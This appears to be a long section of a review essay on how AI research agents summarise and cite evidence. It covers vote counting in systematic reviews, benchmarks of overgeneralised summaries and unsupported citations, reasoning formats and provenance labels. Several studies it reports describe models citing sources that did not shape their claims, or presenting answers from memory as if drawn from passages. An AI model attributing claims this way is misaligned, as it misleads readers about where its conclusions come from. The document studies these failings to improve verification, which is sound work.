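Even with all 40 studies, a count may be the wrong summary. Systematic reviews try to find and assess all the studies on a question, and the researchers who write them have rules for summarizing the results. One set is in the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that publishes such reviews in health. In the chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) point out that writers who use phrases such as "most studies found" are counting votes, perhaps without realising it. Such writers seldom explain what they counted as a vote, so readers cannot tell whether the method was sound.

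Many writers count a study as favourable only if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. McKenzie and Brennan call this method unacceptable because a small study can miss a real effect. Suppose four trials each give a treatment to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and in every trial 60% recover with the treatment and 50% with the placebo. No single trial is significant (*p* is about 0.15), so this method counts none of them as favourable. Together the trials compare 400 patients with 400, and the same ten-point difference is significant (*p* is about 0.004). A system that reported "no study found a significant benefit" would badly mislead readers, even though the sentence is accurate.

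McKenzie and Brennan accept a count based only on the direction of each result when the studies don't report enough to combine their effects. Such a count can indicate whether there is any effect, but it ignores the size of the effect and of each study. Suppose three trials with 50 patients per group find recovery rates six percentage points higher with the treatment, and one trial with 1,000 per group finds a rate two points lower. Three of the four trials favour the treatment, but the average weighted by group size is about one point against it.

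Pooling, or meta-analysis, calculates such a weighted average from the size and precision of each study's effect. McKenzie and Brennan prefer this method, but a single average can also mislead if some studies show harm and others show benefit, as in this example. Missing or biased studies distort both pooled results and counts.

The standard also changes what the 17 favourable studies mean, and the phrase "17 of 40 studies were positive" doesn't show which standard was used. If each of the 17 found a significant benefit, they would be strong evidence that the treatment works at least sometimes, since a useless treatment would produce only about one such result in 40 studies. But if "positive" refers only to the direction of the result, a useless treatment would produce about 20 positive studies.

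### How language models widen the conclusions of single studies

A system can also overgeneralize before it counts anything, by making one study's conclusion broader than its authors did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

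- A statement about a whole category, with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied.
- A recommendation, such as that doctors should use a treatment.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 summarized the result by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the dose and the 26 weeks, and added a general claim about safety.

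The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. It gives the same count for the summaries that four of the newer models wrote of those abstracts. The second prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
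| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

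Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who summarize medical articles for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain them, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts, they report a ratio of 39, although the share with a broad conclusion rose less than fivefold, from 20% to 89%.

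Some of the changes counted are small, such as "is associated" in place of "was associated". The count also includes broader conclusions regardless of whether the evidence justified them. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current rates may be quite different. Quoting a study prevents overgeneralizing because it preserves the original tense and limits. If a system rewords each study and then writes "most studies find that dulaglutide is effective", it generalizes twice, from the patients in each trial to patients in general and from the retrieved trials to all trials.

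### Agents that write conclusions about health

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested the whole task, from searching for studies to writing a general conclusion. Their benchmark turns the objectives of Cochrane reviews into questions and uses the reviewers' conclusions as reference answers. By October 2026 it had 9,214 questions. For the main test, they used 268 reviews published after the eight systems' training data ended. They also blocked access to the reviews so that the systems had to work from other evidence.

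A program split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports multiplied by the share that it does not contradict. If the review supports six facts out of ten and contradicts two, precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers.

The best of the eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337 without access to the reviews and 0.508 with access. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411 without access. Depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

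These scores probably make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. A true fact lowers precision if the review does not mention it. The judgements are also difficult. Two doctors who checked precision gave the same label to only 69% of the facts.

Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 answers. Eighteen contained mistakes in combining the evidence, while only six contained mistakes in finding or choosing sources. Some systems presented "very uncertain" evidence with confidence, and others invented the size of an effect. The sample is small, but it suggests that better search alone would not prevent these mistakes.

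Systems that could open the reviews also made mistakes. OpenEvidence, a search service for doctors, contradicted the review on at least one fact in 50.8% of its answers. A quote-only system does well on such questions because it can copy the reviewers' conclusion. It makes sense to look for a systematic review before trying to combine the studies.

### Bad links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims

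A citation in a research report can fail because the link is broken, the page is about something else, or the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. A program can find broken links, and a reader can usually spot an irrelevant page at a glance. An unsupported claim is harder to catch because the reader has to compare it closely with the source.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for five of the models.

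| Model | Link works | Source is relevant | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

More searching made claims less likely to be supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They report an average drop of about 42 percentage points. The links still worked and the sources were still relevant, so a reader who checked only those would not have noticed the drop.

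Part of this drop may come from the method, which compares each sentence with one source at a time and so rejects claims that need several sources to support them. Longer searches probably lead to more claims of this kind. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the writer may have meant it to cover only some of them.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared each statement in a report with every source the report listed. They called a statement unsupported only if none of the sources supported it, so a misplaced citation could not affect the result. Among five commercial research agents in August 2025, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. A sentence that needs several sources together would still count as unsupported.

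The exact percentages are doubtful. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human annotators about support (a correlation of 0.62). GPT-5 has the same reported score, 87.5%, on three different measures, which may be a copying error. Gemini's reported citation accuracy is 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

The same study measured whether answers to debate questions covered both sides. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", assumed a position. The research agents gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers. If every source in such an answer is accurate, checking each citation will not reveal what the agent left out.

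Unsupported claims can enter a report at different stages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received, and traced errors in the final report back to the agent that introduced them. An agent could make a content error by writing something its material did not support, or a citation error by, for example, using an uncited note or dropping a reference.

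Agents that summarized one document at a time were usually reliable, while those that combined documents made far more mistakes. TrajectoryKit provides the clearest comparison because it uses the same small model at every stage. Its mistake rate was 14.9% for single-document summaries, 50.0% for research notes and 92.5% for the agent that wrote the report. In the other two systems, different agents used different models, so weaker models may explain some of the mistakes.

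In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the agents that wrote its notes. Only about 31% of the report's errors were about content. In the rest, the agent had material that supported the sentence but handled the citations badly.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the agent that assembles the report extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%, with no clear change in the quality of the reports. The standard errors are three to four points, so chance could explain the gain. Still, the first fix takes little effort and keeps the original wording available until the last step.

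### A bound on the unsupported citations that pass a check

If agents make this many mistakes, a system needs an automatic check, but automatic judges of whether a source supports a claim also make mistakes. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the share of citations judged unsupported in the same answers ranged from about 3% to about 18% across five judges. When one judge flagged a citation, another usually accepted it, so it is unwise to compare error rates from studies that used different judges.

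Goo and colleagues do not try to find a perfect judge. Like Jenkins and Cardei, they use labelled examples to set a threshold, here one that catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations:

1. People label a set of citations as supported or unsupported.
2. The judge gives each unsupported citation a score for how well supported it seems.
3. A program sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With *n* scores and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
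4. In new reports, the system flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 unsupported citations and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This is true even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge will also flag many good citations, which someone then has to review.

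The condition that new errors resemble the labelled ones can easily fail. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which the judge could easily reject. When they applied it to harder cases, claims that people had labelled as unsupported, it caught only 37% of them instead of 90%. Resetting the threshold with citations like those in the reports restores the guarantee but requires more review.

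The guarantee covers the share of unsupported citations that the check catches, not the share that remain in a report. With a 10% miss rate, a report with 50 unsupported citations would keep about five, and one with 200 would keep about 20. The guarantee is also an average over many sets of labelled citations, so a particular threshold may miss somewhat more.

The method has a more basic limit for general conclusions because it checks one passage at a time. If a system cites nine trials accurately and ignores 23 that found no benefit, every citation can pass. Goo and colleagues leave it to future work to judge whether the whole body of evidence justifies a conclusion.

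### A citation form for general claims

A general claim needs a citation that covers the studies against it as well as those in favour. For the treatment tested in 40 studies, it could look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | 9 of the 12 trials retrieved favour the treatment |
| Inclusion rule | Trials in adults that compare the treatment with a placebo; one result per trial, recovery after six months |
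| Standard | The direction of the result, whether or not it is significant |
| For | 9 trials, each with its number of patients, its effect and a quoted result |
| Against | 3 trials, with the same details |
| Search | Two databases up to 1 June 2026; the 12 highest-ranked results, with citation counts affecting the rank |
| Not read | 28 other trials in a public register |

The inclusion rule and the standard prevent the system from choosing whichever result suits the conclusion. McKenzie and Brennan want reviewers to plan their methods in advance and use only one outcome per study, so the system should fix the rule and the standard before it reads the results.

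Listing the rows for and against follows their advice to show a table of results with any synthesis. A program can check the quotations and recount the rows, and a reader can check a few trials. Listing the number of patients matters because counting rows gives small and large trials the same weight. The quoted results also preserve details such as "through 26 weeks", which the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment tended to omit.

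The last two rows show the claim's scope. McKenzie and Brennan require reviewers to state the limitations of their method and word their conclusions cautiously. In another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, *Reporting the review*, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues add that the caveats should be the same in the main text, the abstract and any other summary. The one-sentence answer should therefore include "of the 12 trials retrieved", even if it links to the full table.

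For the town's bridges, the same form has two entries showing cracks, none showing a bridge without cracks, and no list of all the bridges. The system can tell the resident that engineers found cracks in Alder Bridge and Birch Bridge and that the file contains no results for any others. It would need a list of the town's bridges before it could say anything about most of them.

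## Showing the reasoning along with the quotations

A system can print the formula behind a calculated total and list the studies behind a general claim. It should likewise show the reasoning behind an inference, because a reader who sees only a conclusion and two quotations has to work out how they are connected. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main work in checking a research agent's report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, not reading. A system can do much of this tracing for the reader by writing out the argument.

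### The licence question as a written argument

An answer in this form begins with the quoted premises and the bridging premises. Numbered steps follow, each naming the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and the last step is the conclusion. For the question about Holt's licence, the answer could look like this:

| Label | Statement | Basis | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | "Dana Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March 2025." | R1 | Program |
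| P2 | "Holt's inspector's licence expired on 31 January 2025." | R2 | Program |
| B1 | Both records are about the same Holt | Assumed | Judgement |
| B2 | Holt did not renew the licence before the inspection and held no other | Assumed | Judgement |
| 1 | The licence had expired 31 days before Holt inspected the bridge | P1, P2, B1 | Program for the dates, judgement for the rest |
| 2 | Holt had no valid licence on the day of the inspection | 1, B2 | Judgement |

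A program can confirm that both quotations occur in the records, that each step relies only on lines above it, that the argument uses every premise, and that the two dates are 31 days apart. It can't determine whether B1 and B2 are true. Checking whether each step follows from its basis also takes judgement, but the format makes this easier for an automatic judge because the judge receives one small step and all its premises.

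The labels also show what a correction affects. If a clerk finds a letter renewing the licence in February, B2 is false, so a program can withdraw the conclusion but keep step 1. If the town turns out to have two inspectors named Holt, both steps lose their support.

The format can't reveal a premise that the system failed to write down. If B2 were missing, the program's checks would still pass, and only a judge who asked whether step 2 follows from step 1 alone would notice the gap.

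### EntailmentBank's trees

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi et al., 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 arguments like this for answers to school science questions. Each argument is a tree, with known facts at the ends of the branches and the answer at the root. Every statement in between is linked to the facts or earlier statements it follows from.

One tree explains why volcanic eruptions can kill plants. Eruptions produce ash clouds, and ash blocks sunlight, so eruptions can block sunlight. Producers die without sunlight, so eruptions can kill plants. The second step also depends on the fact that plants are producers, which the tree leaves out. Even people writing arguments for this purpose can miss a bridging premise.

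In the easiest test, a language model received exactly the facts that each tree needed and only had to arrange them and write the intermediate statements. It got 35% of the trees completely right. The scoring compared each tree with the recorded one, so it probably marked some valid arguments wrong. Current models would surely do better, but the trees still show clearly what a complete chain of support looks like.

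### CoTAR and DecompTune

Later methods have models produce part of such an argument along with an ordinary answer. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) told a model to go through the passages before writing an answer with citations. Depending on the version, the model first listed the relevant spans, explained how each passage answered the question, or only named the relevant passages.

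One test used GPT-4 on QuoteSum, a dataset whose answers join quotations with connecting words. When the answers cited spans, listing the spans before answering raised the average of several citation scores from 77.8 to 81.9. When the answers cited whole sentences, writing out the sentences first raised the average from 75.8 to 79.1. None of the versions improved citations to whole passages.

Listing spans first also made the quotations more exact. The share copied word for word from the cited passage rose from 81% to 90%. It fell to 70% when the model wrote its own sentences first, perhaps because it then quoted those sentences instead of the source. CoTAR's lists contain evidence but no steps from the evidence to a conclusion, and QuoteSum's questions rarely need such steps.

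*Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) presents DecompTune, a method that trains a model to find the sentences that support an existing answer, including when no single sentence is enough. For example, the answer to whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality is "Yes, both were American". The model breaks this answer into two claims, that Derrickson is an American director and that Wood is an American filmmaker, and attaches an exact sentence to each. The answer names neither man, but the model can supply the names because it also reads the question and the documents.

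Breaking up the answer helped even without training. GPT-4.1 mini's F1, which compares its citations with the known correct ones, rose from 0.70 to 0.80 on MuSiQue and from 0.61 to 0.75 on HotpotQA. On QASPER it fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

For the training, a language model wrote units and reasoning for about 90,000 answers whose correct citations were already recorded. In the first stage, two small Qwen models learned to imitate this material. In the second, they practised by reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that earn higher rewards. They earned rewards for following the format, for citing text that occurs word for word in the documents, and for citing the right sentences. If *C* is the set of sentences cited and *G* the set of correct ones, the third reward is:

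|*C* ∩ *G*| / (0.25 |*C*| + 0.75 |*G*|)

The weights penalize a missing sentence more than an extra one. If an answer needs two sentences, a model scores 0.57 for citing only one of them and 0.89 for citing both plus an irrelevant third. The reward for exact copying was also necessary, because without it the share of exact citations soon dropped during training.

The table compares the smaller Qwen model (7 billion parameters) with two commercial models that received instructions but no training. The F1 scores cover four datasets. The last two columns are GPT-4.1's ratings, from 0 to 1, on six datasets.

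| Model | F1 | Citations together support the answer | Each citation supports part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.407 | 0.565 | 0.619 |
| Qwen after stage 1 | 0.404 | 0.439 | 0.629 |
| Qwen after both stages | 0.642 | 0.721 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.608 | 0.721 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.501 | 0.692 | 0.819 |

Imitation alone did not raise F1, but it let the model do in one call what took the untrained model several. The F1 improvement came from the second stage. The trained model had an advantage on the F1 test because its training questions came from the same four datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 had higher ratings in both columns on the other two datasets, which consist of summaries. The main comparison lacks a model trained with the same rewards but without the units, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from breaking the answers into units.

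### Citations piled at the end of a sentence

Models seldom place citations this precisely on their own. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, first released in February 2026) introduced MuRGAT, a benchmark with questions about videos, their sound and the figures they show. Models must explain their reasoning and cite the medium and the time, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. The evaluation splits each sentence into single facts and checks each fact against the citations.

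Human annotators examined 600 sentences written by four models. Of these sentences, 89 had more than one citation, and 71 of the 89 had all their citations together at the end. The share was 81.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (47 of 58 sentences) and 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro (15 of 21).

Putting all the citations at the end of a sentence hides which source supports which part. Suppose a system writes "Holt inspected Alder Bridge after the licence had expired" and cites R1 and R2 at the end. A reader can't tell which record gives the inspection date and which gives the expiry date, and may have to read both to check each fact. That is easy with two records, but a sentence with three facts and four long sources leaves twelve pairings of fact and source to consider. Citing this way also makes "after" look like something a source states, when the system inferred it from the two dates.

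Wan and colleagues see less of a problem. In each of the 71 sentences, the annotators linked every citation to every fact, which the researchers take as a sign that the citations applied to the whole sentence. But the annotators made these links before judging which citations each fact needed, and when citations are grouped at the end of a sentence, annotators have little reason to link them to some facts and not others. In the paper's example, a sentence cites the audio and the picture at the end, but one of its two facts needs only the audio.

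The benchmark scores only sentences about what a viewer could see or hear. It leaves out reasoning such as "Therefore, the statement is incorrect", because no moment in the video shows that. A model can get a perfect score even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its observations. When the researchers had models add citations after writing, the models tended to attach abstract reasoning to random moments. In a written argument, a reasoning step like this would cite earlier steps instead of a source.

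However, more structure can make answers less accurate. Wan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash plan its answer as a program, with evidence attached to each operation. On one dataset, this raised the citation score by 9.6 points on average but lowered answer accuracy by 7.4 points. The test had about 100 questions, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

### Asking again with only the cited text

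A designer can test whether citations are sufficient by giving a model the same question with only the cited text and seeing whether it reaches the same answer. If a system cited only R1 for the claim that Holt's licence had expired, the model should fail to reach that answer, because R1 does not mention a licence.

The test needs a comparison run with no text at all, because a model may know the answer already.

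| Only the cited text | No text | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | No answer | The cited text was enough for this model |
| Same answer | Same answer | Nothing, since the model may have used its memory |
| Different answer | Either | The citations are incomplete, or the model's answers vary from run to run |

Repeating each run several times helps distinguish the two explanations in the last row. But even a clear pass does not establish entailment. A model that receives R1 and R2 may well answer that Holt was unlicensed without stating premise B2, so the test can't replace a list of bridging premises.

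The test can be exact if ordinary software draws the conclusion. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a system that answers 128 questions about each of sixteen invented companies from their public records. A small model marks spans of text but writes none, and fixed rules calculate the answers. For its best-supported answers, the system stores the evidence and the rule in a certificate, so anyone can repeat the derivation by running the rule on that evidence alone.

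Of the 45 certified answers that the scoring program could mark right or wrong, 42 (93%) were right. All three errors came from a rule that treated the job category with the most advertisements as the one with the most vacancies. An error that Al Ameen later fixed shows the problem more clearly. From a sentence about salary letters going out to "around 400 of the team", the system concluded that the company had 400 employees, when it had 450. The quotation was exact and the derivation replayed perfectly, but the rule treated the number of people receiving letters as the total number of employees.

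Four language models received the same records and had to support their answers with exact quotations. Each model gave between 97 and 397 answers backed by quotations, compared with the 54 certified answers, but only 49% to 73% of those that could be marked were right. Al Ameen then had judges who did not know the correct answers decide whether the quotations established the models' claims. The table covers correct answers with exact quotations.

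| Model | Quotations establish the answer, original records | After adding 64 plainly written articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 of 54 (65%) | 228 of 253 (90%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 42 of 156 (27%) | 263 of 356 (74%) |
| Gemma 4 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 189 of 257 (74%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 98 (3%) | 91 of 190 (48%) |

The original records did not answer many of the questions, such as whether a company was preparing to raise money. The right answer was usually "no", so a model could guess it and quote a sentence about last year's accounts. Once articles stated more of the answers, the quotations became much better evidence. These rates therefore depend on the documents as much as on the models.

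Replay also limits what a system can answer. The 54 certified answers cover only 2.6% of all the questions. Of the 363 facts stated in the added articles, Al Ameen's system got 106 right with evidence, including answers without a full certificate, while Mistral got 254 right with quotations that established them. Al Ameen, the study's only author, developed the system while reading the same invented records, so it could be less accurate on new material. Al Ameen has designed a test of whether the language models' quotations are sufficient but has not yet run it.

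### Whether the displayed steps produced the answer

A replayed certificate shows how the system got its answer, but a language model's citations and steps may not, even when they are correct. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced the model to make it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany could answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had relied on the document.

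They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources. It answered real search questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a few words that it had cited, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and added them to the end of another document. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite that document too. In one case, it cited a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon as a source on the cast of *Rocky*.

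When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random (116 of 936), 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited (273 of 476), and 55% if the model had cited it for something else (290 of 525).

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. A careful reader might also think that a passage about *Rocky* ending with "Carl Weathers" offers some support. The Nixon speech shows more clearly that the model sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words, but that citation is incorrect, as anyone who opened the speech would see. The experiment doesn't directly count citations that are correct but unfaithful.

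The researchers also ran a version of the sufficiency test on the 679 cases in which the model had cited a planted phrase. They found that the model repeated its statement in 38% of cases when it received only the documents it had originally cited, and in 17% when it received only the altered document. The 38% figure is low, which could mean that many of the original citations were insufficient, but the model's wording also changed easily whenever its input changed. The researchers did not test the model without documents, so it may have repeated some statements from memory.

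Changing the evidence would test faithfulness more directly. If a designer changes the expiry date in R2 to 31 January 2026, a system that relies on R2 should no longer conclude that the licence had expired. Wallat and colleagues list a condition of this kind but leave testing it to future work, because a model could give the same answer for another reason.

### When a valid argument is enough

If a reader has checked the whole argument about Holt and found that the quotations are exact, a complete register lists one Holt and no renewal, and both steps follow, it makes no difference whether the system reasoned from the records or guessed the answer first. People judge a mathematical proof by its steps, however its author found them. DecompTune depends on this too, since its units come after the answer and can't have produced it.

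Most readers check less than that. In a long report they may open a few sources and treat the other citations as a sign that the system had good reasons. That inference is sound only if the system finds quotations more easily for right answers than for wrong ones. On 359 of Al Ameen's questions whose correct answer was "no", Mistral attached exact quotations to 32 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so a quotation gave the reader no reason for confidence.

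How the system reached its answer also matters when a conclusion depends on what the sources leave out. A system that first picks the answer "unlicensed" and then looks for support will find R1 and R2, and can stop there without searching further for a renewal letter. Its written argument could be identical to one from a system that had read the whole file. A reader who can't check B2 independently needs to know whether the system read the whole file.

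## Labelling statements as quoted, summarised or inferred

Most answers have no room for a written argument like the one about Holt's licence. A provenance label is shorter and shows how a statement relates to its sources, for instance whether the system copied, condensed or inferred it. Readers can then first check the sentences most likely to contain an error.

### Three sets of labels

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces 5,199 English and Chinese sentences to their source sentences and labels each link. A link is a quotation if the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence, a compression if it paraphrases or summarises the source, and an inference if it follows logically from the source. The label "others" covers the rest, such as contradictions. A sentence with several sources can have a different label for each.

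Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to write such labels as it answers. They dropped the label "others" because it was rare and vague. They count a close paraphrase as a quotation, while TROVE puts paraphrases under compression. Their rules for annotators are stricter than their definition and allow only small grammatical changes, so the boundary of quotation is unclear even within the paper.

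Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, wanted to decide which sentences need a citation at all. Their labels therefore record where the content of a sentence comes from:

- **Query:** the sentence only repeats the user's question.
- **Retrieval:** the retrieved passages support at least part of it.
- **Response:** it follows from earlier sentences of the answer alone, like the result of a subtraction.
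- **Model:** it rests only on the model's own knowledge. One example is the formula of phenol in an answer whose passages give only the molar mass.

Annotators labelled the sentences of 1,200 answers by four models. They put 87.0% under retrieval, 9.3% under response, 3.1% under model and 0.6% under query.

### One answer under all three sets

Suppose the resident asks whether Holt's inspection of Alder Bridge is valid, and a system writes the six sentences below. The labels follow the published definitions as closely as possible.

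| Sentence | TROVE | GenProve | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The question is whether Holt's inspection of Alder Bridge is valid. | None | None | Query |
| 2. Dana Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March 2025. | Quotation | Quotation | Retrieval |
| 3. Holt's licence as an inspector ran out on 31 January 2025. | Compression | Quotation | Retrieval |
| 4. It had therefore expired 31 days before the inspection. | Inference | Inference | Response |
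| 5. The law requires bridge inspectors to hold a licence. | None | None | Model |
| 6. The inspection is therefore invalid. | Inference, if annotators accept it | Inference, if annotators accept it | Response |

The disagreement about sentence 3 matters if readers take "quotation" literally. Sentence 3 has "ran out" where R2 has "expired", so a string comparison would fail, even though GenProve's definition allows the sentence as a quotation.

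TROVE and GenProve would link the claim in sentence 4 to R1 and R2, while CiteEval links it to sentences 2 and 3 and requires no citation. If the system had opened its answer with "Holt's licence had expired 31 days before the inspection", CiteEval would have counted the same claim, with the same evidence, as retrieval. CiteEval leaves response sentences out of its citation scores, so a mistaken deduction would not lower them. That is reasonable for a program that scores citations, but a reader needs to know that the system drew a conclusion, wherever in the answer it appears.

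Only CiteEval has a label for sentence 5, which no record supports. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that TROVE's texts, which come from existing datasets, contain no hallucinations. Wei and colleagues told their annotators to remove examples that rely on unsupported facts, so the remaining examples don't show a model how to mark a statement that its sources don't contain.

### Why inference and memory need different labels

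A reader who doubts sentence 4 can open R1 and R2 and count the days. A reader who doubts sentence 5 has to look up the law, because it isn't in the file. If the system labelled both sentences "inferred", the reader might search the records for a rule they don't contain. A corrected date in R2 would also change sentence 4 but not sentence 5, and a change in the law would do the reverse.

Sentence 6 needs both marks because it combines the expiry date from the records with a legal rule from outside them. None of the three label sets can show this. "Inference" suggests that the records are enough, and "response" refers to earlier sentences without showing where each came from. A better label would be "inferred from R1, R2 and a rule not in the sources".

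CiteEval has a similar difficulty when a single sentence mixes retrieved facts with facts from the model's memory. In one example, an answer states that a hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic, but the cited passage supports only the part about the hub. CiteEval labels the whole sentence as retrieval, though annotators can add a special citation, numbered 0, for the part about the switch. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems could show readers a similar mark, "[P]", for knowledge the model already had. Because mixed sentences count as retrieval, the 3.1% figure for sentences labelled "model" excludes facts from memory that share a sentence with retrieved ones. It also includes some empty linking phrases, so it is a poor estimate of how often models add facts of their own.

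### Memory behind a citation

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that checking for missing citations is not enough to identify statements a model makes from memory. They took a value that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory.

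Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims this test could classify came from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages (93% to 98%).

The rates depend on how the test changes the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. So the rates don't measure how often a model relies on memory when its passages are accurate.

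An automatic entailment judge did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim. Abbas and colleagues conclude that checks of support inherently cannot detect this problem. This is true in ordinary use, because a remembered date that agrees with the passage will pass any such check. But in their test, they had removed the original date from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage did not contain the remembered value in any of the 35 cases, so a competent judge should have rejected those claims. The judge's poor result here mainly shows that it overlooked changed dates.

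They also tried to detect claims made from memory using the model's internal probabilities. The best signal compared how likely the model was to write the disputed value with and without the passages. It ranked a claim from memory above one from the passages about 79% of the time, which was too unreliable for flagging individual sentences. The signal measures whether the model already knew the value, but a model that knew it may still have taken it from the passages.

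In about a quarter of cases (140), one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the date in the passages and the date it had learned in training, and stated that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful because the reader can tell which date comes from the passages and which from the model without a separate label.

A label is easier to check if it describes the sources instead of the model's history. CiteEval labels a fact "model" only if nobody can find it in, or reasonably infer it from, the question, the passages or the rest of the answer. "Not in the sources" would therefore be a better label than "from memory", but to apply it the system must compare the statement with every passage it retrieved, not just the cited one. CiteEval's automatic version, which uses GPT-4o, was good at identifying which sentences needed citations (an average F1 of 0.957 on 200 answers). However, many of its mistakes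 came from confusing retrieved facts with the model's own, which is the distinction this label depends on.

### How GenProve learns to write labels

GenProve gives each factual sentence a tag containing one or more triples of document number, sentence number and relation. The tag for sentence 4 about Holt would contain (R1, sentence 0, Inference) and (R2, sentence 0, Inference), where sentence 0 is the first sentence of each document.

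To train the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers:

1. Software split the answers and documents into sentences.
2. GPT-4o proposed the triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected unusable examples.
3. Three experts checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether each relation was right. They revised or discarded the failures.

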